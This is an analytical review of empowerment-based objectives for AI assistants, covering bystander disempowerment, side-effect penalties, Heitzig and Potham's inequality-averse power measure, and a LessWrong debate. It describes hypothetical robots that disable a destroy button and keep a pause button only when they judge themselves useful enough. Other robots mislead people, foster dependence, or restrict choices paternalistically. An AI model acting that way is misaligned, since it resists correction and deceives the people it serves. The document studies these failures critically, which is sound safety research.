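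It is hard to tell how complete the protection was, because the paper does not clearly state which assistant it used as the baseline for empowerment. For points, the baseline was the user-only assistant. If the 48% showed no change in empowerment from the random reference assistant, the bystander was no longer disempowered in those layouts. If they showed no change from the user-only assistant, the bystander was still disempowered in almost half of the layouts. The paper also gives one significance level for the 52% and another for the rest. If the researchers sorted the layouts by outcome before testing, a significant rise in the 52% was almost certain, and the average change over all 106 layouts would be more informative.

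The joint assistant still gave the user some help. In the one layout the paper illustrates, both people had more empowerment and more points with it than with a random assistant, but the user had less of both than with the user-only assistant.

The user's loss does not show that protecting a bystander has to be expensive. In the original version of this floor plan, the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had left the hallway clear. But a sum rewards the assistant for every bit it adds to the bystander's total, even when the bystander has lost nothing. The assistant therefore has a reason to neglect the user whenever the bystander would gain more from its attention. A penalty for losses alone would be a better test of what protection costs:

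J_U(π) − λ · max(0, J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π)),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. With this objective, the assistant gains nothing by raising the bystander's empowerment above the reference level, so it can spend the rest of its time on the user.

### Weights, and a list of actions for every bystander

Yang and colleagues say there is no correct answer to whom the assistant should put first. In the storeroom from the beginning of this reference, suppose that moving the box into the corridor raises the trapped user's empowerment from 0 to 3 bits and lowers the bystander's from 2 to 1. If the user's empowerment has weight 1 and the bystander's has weight w, the move changes the robot's score by 3 − w. The robot moves the box if the weights are equal, but leaves the user in the alcove if w is above 3. The number of people matters too. If four bystanders would each lose 1 bit, the robot leaves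 the user trapped even with equal weights.

The assistant also needs to know what each bystander can do, because the calculation includes every action available to them. Yang and colleagues think this requirement may be unrealistic with many bystanders. Mistakes would affect some people more than others. A robot that assumes everyone can step over a low box will calculate that leaving one in a corridor reduces nobody's control, even if a bystander uses a wheelchair.

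Yang and colleagues credit the sum to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, but that paper uses the name for the combined control of a team, measured from all the agents' actions together to the next state:

E_J(s) = max over p(a₁,…,aₙ) of I(A₁,…,Aₙ ; S′ | s).

As in the example of the lamp with two switches, this figure can stay high when one person has no control.

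The combined measure helped teams. When three simulated agents had to reach three different landmarks, adding it to their reward cut the collision rate from 53.3% to 13.3% and raised the success rate from 80.5% to 95.9%. With three simulated cars at road junctions, the collision rate fell from 12.7% to 5.6%. These agents were all working on the same task, so the results are little guide to protecting someone outside the team.

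### Penalties for side effects

Before anyone measured disempowerment, researchers had looked for general penalties that would stop an agent from changing its surroundings more than its task required. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. Write R(s; x) for how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, from 0 if it cannot get there to 1 if it is already there. The penalty is

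(1/N) Σ max(0, R(s_ref; x) − R(s; x)),

where the sum runs over all N states x, and s_ref is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues published in 2020, uses a set of extra goals instead of states. Its penalty for taking action a in state s is proportional to

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

where Q_i is how well the agent could pursue extra goal i afterwards and ∅ means doing nothing. The absolute value makes the agent pay for gaining abilities as well as for losing them, which discourages it from accumulating power.

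Both penalties are based on what the agent itself can still do, which *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* names as the main difference from a measure of human capability. Suppose the robot in the storeroom blocks the corridor with the box but could pull it out again within ten steps. If each step of delay lowers reachability by 1%, no state's reachability for the robot falls by more than 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096. If the robot can push but not pull, every state with the box somewhere else may become unreachable, and the penalty can be far larger. The penalty therefore depends on whether the robot could move the box back, even if it never does. The bystander loses the same 1 bit in either case, for as long as the box stays there.

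One could calculate the same penalties from the bystander's abilities instead of the robot's. Relative reachability would then penalize the robot for blocking the corridor, but not for reversing the gate at random. The absolute value in attainable utility preservation would become a drawback, because it would penalize the robot as much for opening a door for the bystander as for closing one.

Yang and colleagues regard another method by Krakovna and colleagues (2020) as the closest to their own problem. It rewards an agent for leaving the environment in a state where a future agent could do well, but the two agents don't interact. If the future agent arrives only at the end, a robot could block the corridor for 40 steps and clear it just in time without losing any reward, even though a bystander would have had 1 bit less control during those steps.

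In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed adding other agents' expected future rewards to the agent's own, with weights that set how much they count. This can cover people who are present, but it requires an estimate of what they want, which empowerment-based assistants were meant to work without.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham consider many things a person might want, which avoids having to guess what the person does want. They describe their measure as a compromise between reachability and attainable utility, and apply it to people rather than the robot.

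The robot starts with a list of possible goals for each person. A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which the gate is open at noon. For each goal g, the robot calculates V_h(s, g), the probability that person h would reach it from state s if they were pursuing it, with some discount for delay. This probability depends on what the robot and everyone else will do. The person's power, in bits, is

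W_h(s) = log₂ Σ V_h(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the person's possible goals and ζ is a number above 1, usually 2.

If the person can reach any of k goals with certainty, their power is log₂ k, ignoring the discount. In the corridor, with each possible position after three steps as a goal, this again gives 2 bits without the box and 1 bit with it. The result is the same for the bystander who always steps forward, whose effective empowerment was 0 with or without the box. The new measure depends on how that person would have acted with a different goal, so a regular habit doesn't count as a lack of control.

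The exponent ζ makes reliable outcomes count for more. Take a person who might want the gate open or might want it shut, and a robot that reverses their setting with probability q. For q up to one half, the person reaches either goal with probability 1 − q, so with ζ = 2 their power is

log₂ [2 (1 − q)²].

The new measure is 1 bit if the robot never interferes, 0.70 bits if it reverses 10% of the settings and −1 bit if it reverses half of them. Empowerment is 0 in the last case. The new measure can be negative because it distinguishes a gate that is stuck open, where one goal is certain and power is 0, from a gate that opens at random.

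The probabilities come from a model in which people follow habits and social norms part of the time, and otherwise tend to choose the better action but make mistakes. The model also assumes that people expect the worst action the robot has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham include this assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not to describe people realistically.

### Why a loss to the weakest person costs the most

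To combine people's power, the robot calculates

U(s) = −(Σ 2^(−ξ·W_h(s)))^η,

where the sum runs over all people. With ξ = 1, a person contributes 1 to the sum if they have no bits, ½ with one bit, ¼ with two and ⅛ with three. The robot tries to keep the sum low, so it gains less from each extra bit the more bits someone already has.

The table applies this to the storeroom, with 3 bits for a user who can leave freely. It also includes a box position that partly blocks both people.

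| Where the robot leaves the box | User (bits) | Bystander (bits) | Plain sum (higher is better) | Inequality-averse total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the alcove | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Right next to the bystander | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.125 |
| Two cells from the bystander | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.625 |
| Partly in both people's way | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Out of everyone's way | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.375 |

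A plain sum is the same whether the user has 3 bits of power and a bystander has 1, or each has 2. The inequality-averse total ranks the equal split higher, and would do so however much more power the user gained. Even with unlimited bits, when the user's contribution would fall to 0, a bystander with 1 bit would still contribute 0.5, as much as both people together in the equal split.

Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. If everyone else has at least 1 bit, no gain for one other person can make up for reducing somebody from 1 bit to 0. This protection can fail when someone else has less than 1 bit. In the table, the robot scores better by shutting in the bystander than by leaving the user shut in, because one person has no options either way and the user has more to gain. A free person can therefore lose all their options if that frees someone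 else and the robot finds no better place for the box.

The exponent η, which is above 1, makes the robot avoid sharp changes over time. Suppose that two people can either alternate between 1 bit and 2 bits, so that one always has more, or both have 1 bit now and 2 bits later. Ignoring the robot's discount, the two plans are equally good without the exponent. With η = 1.1, the total penalty is 1.458 for alternating and 1.467 for waiting, so the robot chooses alternating. The robot then adds up U over future steps, giving later steps less weight.

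The robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to C^(−β), where C is the action's expected future penalty, so it favors actions with better totals but does not always take the best one. With β = 5 and η = 1.1, the values Heitzig and Potham used in their test, a robot choosing between the two options with a plain sum of 4 would pick the equal one about 77% of the time. They limit the robot partly so that it can explore, and partly because their measure probably leaves out some aspects of power, which a robot that fully optimized the measure might sacrifice.

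### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham worked out the robot's behaviour in a series of simple situations.

| Situation | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| It can label its buttons or leave them unlabelled | Labels them and keeps to the labels, if the person is rational enough to use them |
| It decides how many options to offer | Stops before the person makes too many mistakes |
| It receives an order that may be a mistake | Asks for confirmation, then obeys |
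| People drive on the right | Drives on the right |
| It divides a resource between two people | Usually gives each of them half |
| It finds switches, some of which only it can read | Hands over those the person can use and keeps the rest |
| It can mislead two people about each other | Does so if this raises their total power |
| It can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma | Withholds it unless the person is very unlikely to take it |
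| It has a pause button and a destroy button | Usually enables only the pause button |

Labels matter because a person can use a button only if they know what it does. Suppose the robot can do task A or task B. If it does A without asking, one goal is certain to be achieved and the person has 0 bits of control. If it plans to obey two unlabelled buttons, the person must guess and has −1 bit. With labels, a fully rational person has 1 bit. The robot would therefore act without asking rather than offer a choice that the person can't understand.

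The rule for the number of options is

k ≈ (e^β_h − 1) / (ζ − 1),

where β_h measures how consistently the person picks the option they want. For β_h = 3 and ζ = 2, the robot offers 19 options. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would offer as many as it could. But the smaller menu is still demanding, because the same formula implies that the person picks the right option only about 53% of the time. With ζ = 2 and a fairly consistent person, that figure is always close to one half. A larger ζ would give a shorter menu and fewer mistakes.

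In the confirmation example, the person makes mistakes 10% of the time and values an outcome 1% less for each step of delay. Heitzig and Potham originally calculated that the robot would ask for confirmation twice, but their formula left out the delay caused by the first round of questions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, their 2026 paper, includes this delay, and the robot asks only once. The person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two.

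The robot's objective penalizes inequality in power, not in resources. If a person's power in bits equals the square of the share they receive, splitting one unit equally between two people leaves each with 0.25 bits and gives a total score of 1.68, where lower is better. The robot would instead give everything to one person, which leaves that person with 1 bit and the other with none, for a total of 1.5.

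In the switches example, people gain power while the robot gains more. The person can read fewer than half of the switches in each box the robot opens. The robot immediately hands over the ones the person can read and moves on to the next box, because handing over the rest would take time without helping the person. Its objective includes only human power, so the robot isn't penalized for the growing difference.

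In the example about deception, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each reaches their goal with probability ¾. If only one does, the one who cooperates succeeds with probability ⅓ and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each succeeds with probability ⅙. Each person therefore does best to cooperate if the other won't, and not to cooperate if the other will. If their beliefs about each other are correct, only one cooperates, and the robot's total is 10. If the robot makes each of them wrongly expect the other not to cooperate, both cooperate and the total is 3.56. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the difference between what people believe others will do and what the robot expects those others to do.

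The coma pill and two-button examples show how the robot can restrict people to protect their future power. In the pill example, the person can reach 100 goals while awake and one in a coma. The robot provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it at each step is below about one in a million. A robot that looked only one step ahead could count the pill as one more option.

The robot usually disables its destroy button because being destroyed would permanently end its help to people. Whether it leaves the pause button on depends on how much it helps and how often it expects people to press the button. In the 2026 paper's example, the robot's help raises a person's baseline power from 90 to 100 in the model's units, and the robot keeps the pause button enabled only if it expects people to press it less than about once in 11 steps. The people most likely to lose the button are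 therefore those who most often want to stop the robot. Heitzig and Potham list accepting correction among the robot's likely behaviours, but here whether the robot accepts correction depends on its own estimate of how useful it is.

To discourage the robot from making people dependent on it, they suggest that it should plan as though it had a small chance of breaking down, or even of starting to minimise people's power.

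These results are calculations for small models. The 2025 paper also includes one learning experiment, in which a locked door separated a simulated person from part of a grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing the person's goal. The grid held only one person, so the experiment did not test the rule for comparing people, which is the part of the objective meant to protect bystanders.

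### Stronger protection and its price

The 2026 paper keeps the main steps but derives them from explicit requirements. One is that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, without reversing their order, must improve the total. Another is that some losses must be so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can offset them. A plain sum violates both requirements. Either one, combined with the paper's other requirements, leads to the exponential form above.

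The paper also works out how far the protection of a person's last bit extends in a crowd. When one person falls from 1 bit to 0, gains for k others who start with 1 bit each can never make up for it if

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

With ξ = 1, this protects a person against the interests of only one other person. If two others each go from two options to five, the total falls from 1.5 to 1.4, which counts as an improvement, so the robot accepts the first person's loss. Protecting a person against 99 others requires ξ = 6.64. Then a small gain for someone with 2 bits counts a hundredth as much as the same gain for someone with 1 bit, so the robot would work almost entirely for the people with the least power. Heitzig and Potham accept that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it with the idea that every individual has certain minimal rights.

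They also suggest that an assistant could work for one person as long as its actions do not reduce total human power in the long run. This resembles the case of the user and the bystander, but the total includes the user's gains, which can offset the bystander's losses. By the figures in the storeroom table, the robot could put the box right next to the bystander, because a total of 1.125 is better than the starting 1.25. To protect the bystander, the robot would need a separate limit for each person. In a crowded room, it might then have no permissible way to help the user.

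The list of possible goals is another weak point. Heitzig and Potham warn that it can distort the measure if it divides some goals into many more variations than others. For example, a lamp with eight brightness levels adds 3 bits to a person's power if the list treats each level as a goal, while a door that opens and shuts adds 1 bit. The robot would then sooner take away the door than the lamp. If the list had only on and off for the lamp, the lamp would count no more than the door. The 2026 paper considers making every state a goal, so designers would not have to choose a separate list. The result would then depend on how finely the robot's model divides the world into states.

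Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to make the whole approach fail, particularly through models of people or lists of goals that are convenient but wrong. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that empowerment, goal attainment or the measure they place between the two is a safe objective by itself. The third measure is how much a person's behaviour and its results reveal about their goal. They prove that it can stay the same while the person's chance of reaching any goal falls to zero. For example, if a machine serves coffee to everyone who wants tea, and tea to everyone who wants coffee, the drinks it serves reveal perfectly what each customer wanted. Measuring goal attainment would detect this failure, but in a separate manuscript the same researchers examine how an agent that maximises attainment could manipulate the choice of goals on which its score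 depends.

Song and colleagues warn that optimising for empowerment can lead an agent to exploit the measure or explore in unsafe ways. They recommend using empowerment alongside measures of task success and explicit safety checks, and evaluating agents in isolated test environments.

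## What the cases share and where the measure gives wrong answers

Researchers have calculated the control of players, pedestrians, users and bystanders under very different assumptions.

| Study | Whose control | Horizon | Assumed behaviour of others | Reference policy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guckelsberger and colleagues, game companion | Player and companion | 2 turns | Player random, enemies predictable | None | Hand-built scenes |
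| Guckelsberger and colleagues, game opponent | Player and opponent | 3 turns | Player random | None | Hand-built scenes |
| Salge and Polani | Person and robot | Short | Robot follows a fixed rule | None | Proof-of-principle simulations |
| Van der Heiden and colleagues, crowd robot | Pedestrians | 1 step | A neural network predicts it | Invisible robot, for travel time only | Simulated crowds, ratings from 30 people |
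| *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | User | Long, discounted | Assistant follows its own policy | Random assistant, for game reward only | Simulated users |
| Yang and colleagues | User and bystander | 3 steps | Everyone random | Random assistant | 400 generated grids |
| Shah and colleagues | Every agent | 1.3 seconds (pendulums) | Others' possible actions count as noise | No steering, for the flock only | Simulations of 2 to 125 agents |
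| Heitzig and Potham | Every person | Long, discounted | People pursue many possible goals and make mistakes | None | Small calculations, one learning experiment |

In every row, one agent's figure depends on what the researchers assumed about the others. Only Yang and colleagues compare the same bystander's control under a trained assistant and under a reference assistant. The two flocks differ in the behaviour of all 125 agents, so comparing them can't show who restricted whom.

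None of these studies measured a real person's control or had an independent record of control to check its figures against, so they can't show when the measure is wrong. Small invented cases can show this because the right answer is often obvious in advance. Calculating empowerment exactly in such a case ensures that any error comes from the measure itself.

### When an assistant leaves someone trapped

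A bystander trapped by a box has 0 bits of control and would have 2 bits if someone moved the box. If an assistant leaves the box where it is, the measured loss of control depends on the reference policy.

| Reference policy | Bystander's control under it (bits) | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Act at random, which frees the bystander half the time | 1 on average | 1 |
| Always move the box, as a caretaker did before the assistant took over the job | 2 | 2 |

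Yang and colleagues found a case like this in one of their generated layouts. The assistant could move any box from anywhere, but it left the bystander shut in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there, which they call disempowerment by omission. This disempowerment was more severe when the assistant worked towards the user's goal than when it maximised the user's empowerment, which at least includes the corner among the places the user could go. Across all 100 layouts with this kind of assistant, the rate of disempowerment was 58% under the goal objective and 31% under the empowerment objective.

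Random behaviour is an easy reference to simulate, but few people would say that an assistant owes a bystander whatever outcome random actions would happen to produce. Doing nothing is a more natural standard for a stranger, but it is too lenient for an assistant that has replaced a caretaker, because people may have relied on the caretaker to let them out. Choosing a reference therefore means deciding what the assistant owes the bystander. Researchers could report the loss against several references to show how much the result depends on this choice.

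Averaging over days can also hide a loss. Suppose that the box traps the bystander on half of all days, so that they have 1 bit on average if nobody touches it. A robot that frees the bystander on those days and traps them on the others also leaves them with 1 bit on average. The measured loss is zero, although the robot takes away 2 bits on half of all days.

A day-by-day comparison would detect this. Yang and colleagues took the idea of comparing two courses of events partly from research on harm by Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), which compares how well off a person is when an AI acts and when it does not. In a simulation, one can run the same day twice, with and without the robot, and add up only the losses, but in a real building one has to estimate what would have happened without the robot.

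### A locked gate ten steps away

A bystander stands in a long corridor, and a robot locks a gate that the bystander could have passed on their tenth step. The table shows how many cells the bystander can reach in either direction.

| Horizon (steps) | Cells with gate open | Cells with gate locked | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 10 | 21 | 20 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 41 | 30 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 201 | 110 | 0.87 |

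At a horizon of three steps, the gate has no effect on the measure. At longer horizons the measured loss grows but never quite reaches 1 bit, because the other half of the corridor stays open. The measured loss would be the same if the gate were the only way out of the building.

Adding up control over a whole episode helps if the bystander walks to the gate. In three steps, someone standing right in front of the locked gate can reach four cells instead of seven, a loss of 0.81 bits. But a bystander who has learned that the gate is locked may give up going there, and the measured three-step loss then returns to zero even though the gate is still locked.

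Yang and colleagues illustrate empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, only one of whom has a key. They point out that the agent with the key has more control even if it never leaves. But they measure empowerment over only three steps, so the key affects an agent's score only when the agent is almost at the door.

Heitzig and Potham avoid a fixed horizon by giving less weight to goals that take longer to reach. Suppose a person has three goals close at hand and a fourth beyond the gate, ten steps away. If each step reduces a goal's value by 1%, the distant goal has a value of 0.90, and locking the gate lowers the person's power from 1.93 to 1.58 bits. To calculate this, the robot needs a model that is accurate ten steps ahead and a list of goals that includes the far side of the gate.

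### A pharmacy and three benches

Suppose someone can walk to a pharmacy that stocks their medicine or to any of three park benches. Closing off any one of the four places costs

log₂ 4 − log₂ 3 = 0.415 bits,

whether it is the pharmacy or a bench. A longer horizon would correct part of this error. Without the medicine, the person may soon be too ill to walk anywhere, so closing the pharmacy would also remove many later options. But this works only for things that matter because of what they make possible afterwards. A last visit to a dying parent may open up no further options at all.

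One could also give the goals different weights. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests that a robot could begin with no knowledge of what people want and adjust the weights as it learns. If it eventually gave the pharmacy a weight of 70% and each bench 10%, losing a bench would lower the measure by 0.15 bits and losing the pharmacy would lower it by 1.74. A designer could change how fast the robot learns to set its behavior anywhere between ignoring people's actual goals and relying on guesses about them, but a wrong guess can do more harm when the robot relies on guessing more.

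A third possibility is a fixed list of things that matter to everyone, such as health and shelter. The same paper notes that such lists are hard to compile and that a machine would need a deep understanding of what the items mean.

### Options that a person can't use

A door opens with a four-digit code, and a robot changes the code without telling anyone. The bystander is now locked out in practice. But if they perceive only whether the door is open, the measure gives them 1 bit of control both before and after the change, because one of the 10,000 codes they could type still opens the door.

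Cannell gives a larger example in the LessWrong essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). Anyone could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by typing the right string of characters. Channel capacity counts this money as already theirs. Cannell suggests counting only actions that an agent could realistically work out.

One reader of the essay imagined an AI that makes a person sit in front of a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous empowerment but wouldn't know what they were choosing. In a smaller version, a person has eight buttons that lead to eight different outcomes, and which button leads to which outcome changes every time. If empowerment is calculated using the current order, the person has 3 bits, but because they don't know the order, their chance of getting the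 outcome they want is one in eight.

The measure by Heitzig and Potham gives better results here because it depends on whether people reach their goals. It gives −3 bits for the eight buttons. For the door, where the two goals are getting out and staying in, it falls from 1 bit to almost zero when the code changes. But the robot needs to know what the person knows, which is often harder to observe than where they are standing.

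### Whether people always want more options

Cannell's essay defends empowerment as a goal for very capable AI. It starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power is useful for almost any long-term aim. An AI that increased people's power would therefore not need a detailed model of human values. An AI able to seek power for itself would already have most of the abilities this requires, and would only have to apply them to increasing someone else's power.

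The essay's author gives a mathematical version in the discussion. Write a person's values as

Σ βᵗ V(w_t),

where w_t is the state of the world at time t, V is how much the person values it, and β is a number below 1 that makes later times count less. The claim is that as β approaches 1, the best plan for increasing V becomes nearly the same as the best plan for increasing the person's power. Cannell accepts that this is true only for some kinds of values.

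Critics replied that people gain power in order to use it. Suppose a traveller has a ticket to any one of eight cities, which gives them 3 bits of control. Once they board a train, they can reach only one city, which leaves them with 0 bits. An assistant that protects their empowerment has a reason to keep them on the platform, just as the copilot in *AvE* hovered when its bonus for control was too large. One critic, Charlie Steiner, argued that an AI with this goal would rather have people want power for its own sake than let them use it. Another commenter mentioned tourists in a deep-sea submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. Both groups deliberately give up options because they have decided what to do.

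Cannell answered that these examples use only a short time horizon. The pilot of a lander with limited fuel has to land to have any future. Tourists come back from the submarine with knowledge and a good story, so they exchange one kind of power for another. Similarly, the traveller's assistant would let them board if the city offered sixteen onward journeys, which is 4 bits. But it would approve of the trip only because of where the traveller could go next. If the traveller just wanted to live in that city, and the ticket never expired, even an unlimited horizon would not give the assistant a reason to let them go.

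The essay concedes that some choices, such as eating an expensive meal alone, trade power for pleasure. It proposes learning people's short-term wishes directly and using empowerment only for the long term, which explains the "almost" in its title. One critic replied that someone would still have to decide where the long term begins. The lander hovers if the cut-off is too early, and the AI never lets people spend their money if it is too late.

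Another objection is that an AI could raise people's power by changing what they want. One reader compared two plans. In the first, an AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the second, it spends Monday making the person want more power, so that they gather more resources themselves from Tuesday onwards. The reader could not see how the formula would favour the first plan. Cannell expects a highly capable AI to choose the first because gathering resources itself would be more efficient than changing the person. This would protect people's values only while changing them remained less efficient.

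The sharpest disagreement was about someone who wants to die after a very long and full life. The commenter JenniferRM asked how an AI that maximised this person's empowerment would respond. Cannell said the AI would try to prevent the death and considered this correct, because the wish usually comes from suffering that a capable AI could remove. Another reader objected that assisted dying is legal in several countries and can be morally right.

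Cannell added that an AI working for humanity as a whole might accept some such deaths, since they would hardly lower the total. For the same reason, it could accept a death the person did not want, so the total alone does not settle whether the person's own decision should matter.

### Handing over the car keys

A guest at a party who might drink too much gives their car keys to a friend. The guest could have gone home by car or on foot and now can only walk, so they have lost 1 bit of control. They would have lost the same 1 bit if a thief had taken the keys.

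The friend and the thief differ when the calculation starts before the keys change hands. With a friend who will take the keys if asked, the evening can end in three ways: driving home, walking home with the keys, or walking home without them. That gives 1.58 bits. With a friend who refuses to take the keys, only the first two endings are possible, which gives 1 bit. With a thief who takes the keys whatever happens, only the last is possible, which gives 0 bits. The friend's willingness to take the keys increases the person's control because it adds the option of committing to not driving.

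This solution depends on choosing the right starting point. Yang and colleagues add up control at every step, so their total would include a loss for every step after the person hands over the keys, whether to the friend or to the thief.

Even measuring from the earlier starting point doesn't capture the reason for giving up the keys, which is to prevent a bad decision later. Empowerment is calculated as if people make the best use of their options. A fence at the top of a staircase therefore raises empowerment only if people can fall by accident, because anyone who might jump could choose not to. Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for mistakes, so it can count the fence as a benefit. But their robot may then decide that it knows better than the person, as it does when it withholds the coma pill.

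JenniferRM suggested a simpler rule, that an AI should never act on people without their permission. It could offer to help someone gain more power and wait for an answer. Measuring control in bits can't easily enforce this rule because threats barely change the measurement. A robber who makes someone choose between handing over the keys and taking a beating still leaves them two distinguishable outcomes, which is 1 bit.

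### Control that depends on a helper

An assistant can help someone get around a building by opening any of eight doors on request or by giving them keys to four of the doors. If it opens doors on request, the person has 3 bits of control while the assistant obeys and 0 bits if it stops. If it gives them the keys, they have 2 bits whatever the assistant does.

If the assistant maximises the person's average control and expects to stop working with probability p, it keeps the keys as long as

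3(1 − p) > 2,

that is, as long as p is below one third. An assistant that expects to work 99% of the time would therefore make the person dependent on it.

The objective in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* makes the assistant more careful. For one person and one time step, with the other settings at 1, the assistant tries to minimise the average of

2^(−ρI),

where I is the person's power in bits and ρ measures how strongly the assistant avoids uncertainty. With ρ = 1, it hands over the keys if it expects to fail more than one time in seven. With ρ = 2, it does so above one time in 21. A reliable assistant would still keep the keys. Making it plan as though it might break down, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, changes its choice only if the assumed risk is above these limits.

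Dependence is easier to detect than to discourage. To detect it, one can calculate the person's control with the assistant obeying and again with it switched off. Switching it off reduces control from 3 bits to 0 for the person who has to ask, but leaves it at 2 bits for the person with the keys. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses only the figure with the assistant obeying.

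In the simulations by Shah and colleagues, a weak pendulum reached the top with its neighbour's help. A similar test could switch the neighbour to pursuing its own interests at that point, which would show how much of the weak pendulum's control depended on that help.

### Two robots close two doors

A person can stay in a room or leave through either of two doors that lead to different places. They have three options, or 1.585 bits. Robot A closes one door and then robot B closes the other, so the person can only stay and has 0 bits. There are several ways to divide the loss between the robots.

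| How one divides the loss | Robot A | Robot B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the order in which they acted | 0.585 | 1 | 1.585 |
| By what each would have taken alone | 0.585 | 0.585 | 1.17 |
| By what the person would regain if only that robot's door reopened | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| By the average over both possible orders | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.585 |

The second method leaves part of the loss unexplained, and the third counts some of it twice. Averaging over every order avoids both problems. Economists call the result the *Shapley value*, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. If two robots block the same doorway, and the doorway was worth 1 bit, each robot is responsible for half a bit of the loss.

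Equal shares are reasonable if the robots acted at the same time or without knowing about each other. If robot B saw that the first door was closed, it knew it was about to trap someone, and assigning it the full 1 bit seems fairer. The average does not account for what each robot knew. It also requires a calculation for every combination of agents, or about a million calculations for 20 agents.

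Judging each agent separately can hide a large combined loss. Yang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that keeps booking meeting rooms for a manager. Suppose a colleague can choose between eight rooms, which is 3 bits, and seven managers' assistants each book a different room. Judged alone, each booking removes only 0.19 bits, so a rule that allowed losses of up to 0.2 bits would permit all seven. Together they remove all 3 bits, because only one room is left. Averaging over the possible booking orders assigns each assistant a loss of 0.43 bits, more than twice the loss when it is judged alone.

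A loss can also fall on several people jointly. Suppose two people can open a heavy gate only by pushing together. If the calculation for each person assumes that the other will not push, it gives neither any control over the gate, and it shows no loss for either when a robot locks it. As a pair, they lose 1 bit, because together they could choose whether the gate was open or closed. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions in a footnote that one could also calculate power for groups, but its objective uses only individuals.

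### Stopping an attacker

A guard who restrains an attacker reduces the attacker's control. Suppose the attacker can attack or walk away, and restraint leaves them with one option. The intended victim has 2 bits of control if there is no attack and 0 bits if there is. Let p be the probability of an attack if the guard does nothing.

Restraining the attacker removes 1 bit of the attacker's control and saves the victim 2p bits on average, where p is the probability of an attack. A guard that maximises the sum of both people's control therefore intervenes only if an attack is more likely than not. The simplest form of Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse total makes the guard even more reluctant to intervene, because it is designed to protect everyone's last choice, including the attacker's.

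| Effect of restraint on the attacker | Guard maximises the sum | Guard uses the inequality-averse total |
|---|---|---|
| Two options become one | Intervenes if p is above 50% | Intervenes if p is above 67% |
| Four options become three | Intervenes if p is above 21% | Intervenes if p is above 11% |

In the second row, the guard can prevent the attack while leaving the attacker free to do three other things. Restraint then reduces the attacker's control much less, and the inequality-averse guard acts sooner. Both objectives therefore favour the least restrictive way of stopping someone, as many people would.

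Neither objective depends on who is attacking whom. One requirement behind the inequality-averse total is *anonymity*, which means the result may depend on how much power people have but not on who they are. If the attacker and the victim have equal power, locking up either one gives the same immediate score. Only the prediction of what each will do next can distinguish the two choices, so a guard with a poor model of people might restrain the wrong person.

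The game companion did not have this problem, because its designers had decided in advance to give the enemies' control no weight in its score. Designers could make a similar decision for people by not counting options that take away someone else's options, such as attacking another person. The robot would then have to recognise those options, and some of them are harmless or even useful, such as winning a race or locking one's own front door.

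Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to be more reluctant to give people the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves, because the robot is averse to inequality. They have not analysed this formally. They also leave for later work the question of how much power one person has over another's ability to reach their goals.
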